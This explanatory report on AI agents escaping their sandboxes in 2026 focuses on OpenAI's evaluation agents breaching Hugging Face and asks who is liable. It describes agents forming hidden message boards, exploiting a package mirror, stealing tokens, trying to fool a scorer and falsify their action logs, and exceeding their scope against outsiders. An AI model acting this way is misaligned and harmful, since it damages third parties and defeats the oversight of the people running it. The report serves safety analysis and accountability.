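# Containing AI agents and answering for the harm they do to outsiders

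## What agents, sandboxes and third-party harm are

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal it has been given, with little human direction. Companies sell agents that write software, fill in spreadsheets and look for security flaws. They also run very large numbers of agents on their own computers to train and test new models, and try to confine them to closed computing environments called sandboxes. Agents sometimes escape their sandboxes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing did so and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not the only such case that year.

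Third-party harm here means loss or damage to a person or organisation that, like Hugging Face, had no part in running those agents. It ranges from stolen data to the days that staff spend replacing passwords and working out what happened.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

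Suppose a user asks for a broken program to be fixed. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders and networks the agent may use, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text back. With the file now in the prompt, the model writes some reasoning and a request to change line 40. The harness makes the change, the model requests a test run, and the loop continues until the model writes a message with no tool request.

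One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Each call passes through the harness, where whoever runs the agent can record it, hold it for approval or refuse it, but the loop doesn't require a person to review it.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before and between its actions. Willison likens it to a person thinking out loud, and its purpose is to let the model spend more effort on a hard problem. It also gives anyone overseeing the agent a written record of what the agent was about to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent had to recreate a software package, found a flaw in its testing interface, and used the flaw to copy the original. In its chain of thought, the agent questioned whether this was allowed, then dropped the question within a line: "but allowed? We just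 need solve. Fine."

The record of an agent's reasoning has gaps. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests, models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much it writes from one action to the next, and it rarely wrote anything for the action that counted as cheating.

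### Why so many agents, and why some run without safeguards

Training and evaluating models can involve large numbers of agents because both require many attempts at many tasks. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely in future. In evaluations, testers repeat each task because a model may fail it once and solve it the next time. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026, has 898 tasks. A developer that tried three models on all of them, at four levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each, would launch 32,328 agents. Those multipliers are invented, but the total is consistent with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which says that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens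 of thousands of agents.

Staff cannot read agents' transcripts as fast as the agents produce them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to review afterwards, and even then it had to give much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The versions of a model that customers use come with protections. OpenAI's include classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds. Codex also has an optional second model that reviews risky tool calls before the harness carries them out. Developers run cyber evaluations to learn what a model could do if such protections failed. A model that refuses the task scores zero, which doesn't show whether it could have done it. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July intrusion that it ran ExploitGym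 without the production classifiers to estimate the model's maximal capability.

This is sensible as far as it goes, but it means that agents whose whole task is to break into software run with unusually few restraints, so the sandbox has to supply the restraint that is missing. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model had the ChatGPT harness and instructions. The figure is the company's own, from a test it devised after the intrusion. A capability test has to drop the classifiers, but if the figure is roughly right, it is much less obvious that the test also has to drop the instruction to stay within bounds.

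### Sandboxes and outbound access

OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agent gets its own machine with a command line, a programming language and perhaps a browser, and separate controls determine what that machine can reach. OpenAI's technical report lists the risks those controls addressed: unauthorised outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and network activity that staff could not see or could not trace to a particular model. The last risk concerns attribution, which means establishing which agent carried out an action and whose agent it was.

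The surest control is to cut off network access entirely. But modern programs depend on packages, ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing, and an agent often cannot start a task without them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reviewed the records of its own evaluations. Agents had used the internet most often to install packages, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cybersecurity tasks, they also consulted documentation and, for code-breaking puzzles, an online database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but its cyber evaluations still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Sandboxes for cyber tasks, where the danger is greatest, are therefore among the harder ones to close.

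A common compromise is a mirror, an internal service that fetches packages from the public internet and passes them on to the agent. The agent has no direct internet connection, but the mirror does, and an agent that finds a flaw in the mirror may be able to send other requests through it. Outbound access includes indirect paths like this as well as direct ones. OpenAI used a mirror called Artifactory, made by JFrog, and in July 2026 it was the agents' main way out of the sandbox.

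An agent's access can also expose too much even when the sandbox works as intended. CAISI found that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to fix an old bug in a public software library, sometimes downloaded the latest version of the library and read how other people had fixed the bug. The testers had opened the connection so that agents could install packages, and installing a package was one way o3 got the answer.

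A sandbox also doesn't always cover everything an agent can do. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that comes with the product. Tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Reward hacking and tasks with no solution

What o3 did is called reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a standard, harmless example from about ten years ago, the designers wanted an agent to finish a boat race in a game but rewarded it for collecting targets, so it learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing.

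*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, defines cheating by the damage to the measurement, which occurs when a model exploits the gap between what a test should measure and how its makers built it. The paper separates finding the answer somewhere (as in the example of o3 and the library) from fooling the scoring system (roughly the boat example). AISI defines cheating as a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope, meaning the systems and actions that the agent has authority to use. It doesn't use the word to imply deceptive intent. AISI's definition is more useful for outsiders, because an agent can ruin a test without touching anyone else's property, whereas an agent that exceeds its scope may well be on someone else's server.

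Models cheated successfully in 0.1% to 4.8% of the runs in CAISI's records, depending on the test and the method. CAISI gives these figures as lower bounds, and they mostly concern models from 2024 and 2025. AISI tested newer models and counted attempts to cheat, which every model made. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

When a task has no solution, an agent can easily go from cheating to reaching outside its sandbox. On 8 May 2026, in a training run at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned at length about other ways to get the files, then tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. Nobody had asked it to attack anything,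 and its task had nothing to do with security.

Training can strengthen the habit of probing. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward. OpenAI's review found that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

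Removing impossible tasks would help, but they are hard to identify. In ExploitGym, agents must break into a program through a specified flaw, and METR points out that it is not always easy to tell whether a given flaw allows a break-in at all. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but some of those may be solvable but difficult. Testers can also make a task impossible by mistake. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that nobody could have solved it, and the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

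### The parties

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield trains a model, which makes it the developer. Dunmore builds a harness around the model and runs the resulting agent as a paid service, so it is the operator. A chain of ice-cream shops that asks the agent to predict its summer sales is the user. Before the model's release, Larkfield paid an evaluation contractor called Quill to test whether the model keeps to its limits.

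The agent needs ten years of daily temperatures, and the free source is down. It finds a login that a customer of Tern Weather has left in a public file, uses it, and downloads Tern's paid archive, which slows Tern's service for an afternoon. Tern is the third party. At first, Tern can see only a valid login from an unfamiliar address. It has never heard of Larkfield, Dunmore or Quill, and it may suspect its own customer.

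Several parties could be blamed here. Larkfield trained a model that keeps trying when it fails. Dunmore gave it open access to the internet. Suppose also that Quill had tested it only on tasks that had solutions. The shops wanted a forecast by noon and asked no questions, and Tern's customer was careless with a password.

The names describe roles, and one company can hold several. If Larkfield sells the agent directly to the shops, it is both developer and operator. If Quill, the contractor, runs its tests on its own machines, it is also the operator of those runs. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing in July 2026, holds both roles, and there is no outside user.

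Two legal ideas recur in arguments over who should pay. The first, negligence, makes someone liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Tern, for example, would have to prove that Dunmore skipped a precaution a careful operator would have taken, and that skipping it caused the loss.

Strict liability makes someone liable for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Many legal systems apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. If such a rule covered agents and made the operator liable, Tern would need to show that Dunmore's agent caused the loss, and Dunmore could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful.

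### The two questions

How could a developer prevent a breach of this kind, or at least notice it in time? The answers can be combined, and people differ mainly over which of them to rely on:

- prevent escapes, with sandboxes that hold even against a capable agent;
- watch the agents, with monitors that read their reasoning and actions and raise an alert;
- have outsiders check the developer, because a company may misjudge its own precautions or keep quiet about their failure.

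And who should answer for the harm when a breach happens anyway?

- the developer, which trained the model;
- the operators, users and contractors as well, each according to its part;
- the agent itself, under some new legal status.

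## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the warnings before it

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026. The behaviour behind it had begun two months earlier, and people at OpenAI had already come across parts of it at least three times. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives specifics about what the agents did but far fewer about who at the company decided what. All times are UTC.

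### Notes in the package service

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but many of them used the Artifactory mirror with the same login, which also let them save files there. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and saved a note in Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found notes like it, and over time they built up what OpenAI calls a message board, using only the access they already had.

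On 13 May, two months before the break-in, another OpenAI agent was stuck on a task because it needed the same file. Its run had web access through a controlled service, so it searched Hugging Face's website, where it thought the exercise might have come from. A user had left their Hugging Face access token (a string of characters that works like a password) exposed in public, and the agent tried it.

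By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet, helped in part by information on the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens belonging to third parties. They used the tokens to set up a relay (a small program that passes on web requests) on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July break-in.

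Around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and agents getting online when they shouldn't have. Both continued in June. The delay mattered because the model that later did most of the damage was trained while the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which models benefit from working together through an official tool, and that it probably made Artifactory a more obvious place to leave messages later. If that is right, the models still had the habit after the board was wiped in July.

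### Two alerts and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation found another flaw in Artifactory and gave themselves administrator control of it. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something on the research network was running a port sweep, checking many machines for open connections. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

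OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff had found a message board among agents that were meant to be isolated, and a package service that worked as a bridge. Neither was part of the test. In their defense, agents in ExploitGym are there to hack, so traffic that looks like hacking can seem like a normal part of the test, and all the activity the staff had linked to the test was inside OpenAI's own network.

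The evaluation ran for another week. Agents began running their own commands on Artifactory on 29 June, and by late on 4 July their traffic was so heavy that the service stopped working. That outage interrupted them more than any decision did. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July. It blocked the flaw that had allowed administrator access, and new workloads no longer had the shared login. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

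OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't, at this point, know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Yet responders had identified the board by 27 June, so the finding most likely never got from the on-call staff to the people above them. If so, whoever approved the restart may have thought the only problem was a compromised package server, when the agents had also learned to cooperate.

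The repairs held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed on 6 July. But the agents found a different flaw, and an attempt succeeded at six minutes past midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

### The break-in

The main outside account of how the agents behaved in the new ExploitGym runs is an investigation by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR writes that many of the agents worked for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

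The rebuilt Artifactory had no notes in it, so the agents invented the message board again, this time by creating folders and using the folder names as messages. The main board began when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

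The agents divided the work. One long-running agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the others.

On 9 July agents broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base with freer internet access. The next day an agent found a set of working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return internal files, including passwords for its production systems. Hundreds of agents left other projects and joined in. At 16:07 one of them ran the first command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that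 run its services.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. The attack then lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why the agents stopped, though METR suspects that some outside process killed them. OpenAI can't have stopped them to protect Hugging Face, because it did not yet know that its agents were there. The remaining agents still took a good deal of data over the next day and a half, so the damage might well have been worse if the coordinators had kept running.

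Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company shut the agents out on 13 July and got Modal to close off the program they had been using as a base. When its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company pointed out that no such filters had held the attacker back. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

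*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. When Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July, it could not tell whose agents they were. It supposed that someone had either stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an unrestricted one that was free to download. It doesn't seem to have considered that a leading developer might be running the agents by accident.

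### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents build a message board in Artifactory and reach the internet through it | An internal OpenAI team notices both around 26 May | The board and the route stay open |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a port sweep | On-call responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the board | They advise that the run need not stop |
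| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find the administrator-level compromise; leaders don't know about the board | They take the service offline and revoke credentials |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service | JFrog learns of the flaw | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new board | The agents only | The evaluations continue |
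| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public learns that AI agents did it, but not whose | Hugging Face reports it to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the breach | OpenAI does not connect it with its own agents | It asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
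| 19 July | A tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders link it to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face | They begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies see that they are probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym and cuts off the agents' network access |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone | |

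About nine days passed between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's own alert came almost six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered, too late to limit the damage there. When the first command ran, the alert about the port sweep was two weeks old and the internal team's observation was about six and a half weeks old. Hugging Face had no warning and removed the agents within about two days, mostly over a weekend.

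The alert on 19 July came from new evaluation runs, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in these runs had started breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, and some had regained administrator access to Artifactory with key material that the earlier agents had left there. This set off the monitoring tool at 12:03. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, which was quick compared with everything before it, but in the meantime the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool.

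OpenAI needed some luck to discover the rest. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself. But it is not clear when OpenAI would have found out if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that Sunday.

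### What the agents took

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and got full control of at least one of the machines hosting those workers. They took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but nobody merged the change and it never reached Hugging Face's live systems.

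Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. The file came from CyberGym, another set of cybersecurity tests. Agents also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one because it was a convenient way to move data. This leaked the owner's data, which other people could in principle have read.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean. Tampering would have been the most worrying outcome, because a great many people download and run what Hugging Face hosts. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials across its systems and bring in outside forensic specialists. As a precaution, it also recommended that users replace their access tokens and review their recent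 account activity.

OpenAI says the agents also got into two other places. One was the Modal customer's program, which did not require a login. Modal says that its own platform was not breached, and OpenAI repeats this. The other was a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents found the login in a public archive and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI has found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

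OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked. No outsider has published a full check of any of these statements. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but the extent of the compromise was outside METR's remit. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reconstructions also differ in some details. Hugging Face dates the first command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's first confirmed access of that kind, apparently to the same machine, comes seven and a half hours later. Each company worked from its own partial logs. The gap doesn't change the story much, but it is a reason for some caution about the precise times.

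### What the agents were after

OpenAI has described the break-in from the start as an attempt to get the test answers. In its first statement, the company called the models "hyperfocused" and said they had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test solution, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The technical report, published five weeks later, also describes agents that looked for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face.

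To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke into the target program. METR and Redwood report that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and one of them had checked the method against a real flag. They had this method two days before they got into Hugging Face's servers.

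The agents still needed a way to make their answers look honest. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route. They spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, including by trying to falsify the records of their own actions. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there about how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If so, the agents could have submitted their generated flags on the first night and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

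METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. The reasoning of 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, which gives OpenAI's version some support. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these labels closely and found that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no definite plan and only hoped to find something useful for themselves or for the others on the board.

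I give more weight to the order of events than to those percentages, and the order supports METR's account. Agents that already have a working way to produce every answer have little reason to steal answers. In a statement to Fortune, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood said more bluntly that learning how to trick the scorer was the main reason for the attack. OpenAI's description better fits the earlier searches, such as when an agent looked for a missing file in May.

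Both accounts describe cheating, but they suggest different precautions. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could have put the answers out of their reach. On METR's account, this would have helped little, because the agents already had the answers and were guessing about the rules.

The agents also wrote, often and plainly, that they were going beyond their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too, and continued. According to METR, the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the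 prompt, so it is not clear whether the prompt mentioned other people's systems.

Reservations of this kind occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. A third found that it could send email from the program on Modal and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, but asked the board first. The agent that had found the Hugging Face tokens and built the malicious dataset objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the third agent dropped the idea.

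METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to what was going on. It found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody.

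## Other incidents in which agents reached outside systems

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted other developers to review their own records, and outside researchers began looking for traces of agents on public websites. Together they found most of the other known cases of 2026. In some, as at Hugging Face, agents got past a boundary meant to contain them. In others, someone had set up the test wrongly, leaving no boundary. In still others, testers had deliberately given an agent internet access, and it used that access in ways nobody had authorised.

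### Boundaries that agents got round

The clearest repeat of the July failure came on 20 September, during a training run. An agent running on an internal OpenAI model bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and five days later it announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. He alleges that the pause lasted only five days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The escape seems to have done no damage, but it came after OpenAI had had two months to secure its sandboxes.

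On 11 May OpenAI's agents began opening new accounts every two or three minutes on RubyGems, a site where programmers share packages for the Ruby language, and flooded it with junk files. RubyGems closed registration the next day for four days. Its security team removed over 500 packages, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. For four months security firms treated the flood as an attack on the software supply chain. Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026) reports that one analyst suspected an AI because of the speed and the names, but nobody suspected that an AI developer was responsible.

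The agents had been doing office work. OpenAI says they had to fill in spreadsheets and put together reports without full internet access, and used RubyGems as a makeshift browser to fetch public information. Similarly, the agent of 8 May tried to reach its missing Google Drive files through Artifactory. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, report that the RubyGems agents also ran their own code on a Ruby documentation site and tried to steal RubyGems users' keys through a previously unknown flaw. According to Punto Informatico, Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, says the theft failed, but Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether it had succeeded.

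Another group of OpenAI agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it. In May and June they found a way to write anyway, and left about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes how they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's block on writing, so the case is not quite misuse of permitted access, though it comes close because they were allowed to be online.

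### Boundaries that were never there

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. The search found three incidents across six runs, all in tests from the same evaluation contractor, Irregular. In each test, Claude had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

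In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, which happened to share its name with a real company's website. The model found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the agent used credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and stopped.

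A fourth incident, from January, became known in August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disconnected its target from the network, which made the exercise impossible. The agent tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, then began exploring, took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its text allowance.

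Anthropic had missed this case because the AI agent it assigned to the first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, the review found no other case of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they touched was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had first offered as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been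 luck, because that model continued the attack on most reruns. The open connection therefore explains how the agents reached outside systems, but it does not fully explain what they did there.

A misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests gave a Meta model internet access, and the model hacked another company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular said this was the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating.

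Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and found logins in a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The Associated Press doesn't explain how Gemini got online. A missing boundary is the most likely explanation, given Irregular's involvement and the other cases.

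### Internet access that testers allowed

In late July AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It tested seven models across 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work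 with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI found no harm to the outside world, though it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's own review of the case found Mythos 5 "very difficult" to shift from the attack, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real developers.

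These conditions differ from ordinary customer use in several ways. The agents were assigned to carry out an attack, had an open connection and ran without the classifiers that customers' versions have. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. But this can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

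The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this. But it made no difference to the maintainer that the agent was taking part in a test.

In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, made a more extreme version of the same mistake when it asked agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 of them started probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

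Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, along with 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared. The agents were initially allowed to access the real site, but when the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy, some agents noticed the switch and got around the boundary to reach the real site again.

An agent can also do something wrong using only permitted access. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, an assignment likely to result in at least one harmful form submission. On a Philadelphia police site, the agent filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police.

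### Whose agents they were

Anthropic, Meta and Google have each confirmed the incidents involving their models in Irregular's tests. Outsiders traced several of OpenAI's cases before the company said anything about them.

Kitts and colleagues belong to the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit group of AI researchers that also found the posts on the German wiki. They linked the RubyGems flood to OpenAI using only the public packages. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed as their author, and the agents had fetched 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", but says it could not verify the attempt to steal keys. Infobae objects that OpenAI is judging the case by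 its own intentions rather than by the effect, which was that the registry was closed to new users for four days.

OpenAI has also acknowledged three cases involving government sites. On 18 June one of its agents got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said the agent reached no personal information. Other agents used public pages of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in ways OpenAI had not expected. The company found no sign that they had compromised either site.

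Transluce, an AI research lab, reported two more attempts, both of which appear to have failed. It said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found attempts on Library and Archives Canada that matched the earlier pattern, but the Associated Press notes that Transluce could not confidently link these to OpenAI.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, another nonprofit, identified 18 further websites that he thinks OpenAI's agents used between May and July. Investigators made such findings by matching strings of data, usernames and messages, and they traced some of the activity to addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (The Express Tribune, 2026). Azure has many customers, so an address there proves little by itself. The matching strings are better evidence, and OpenAI's confirmation of the RubyGems case is a reason to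 take the method seriously.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

A dash marks a detail that the accounts named above do not give.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Setting | How the agent got online | Who noticed | How long it took | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Irregular's cyber test | Misconfiguration | Anthropic | About seven months | Outsider's machine taken over, personal data read |
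| From April | Anthropic | Irregular's cyber tests | Misconfiguration | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Three organisations breached |
| May | Google | Irregular's cyber test | — | — | Public after four months | Three companies breached |
| From 11 May | OpenAI | Training on office tasks | Via a package site | RubyGems saw the flood; outsiders traced its source | One day; four months | Registration closed for four days |
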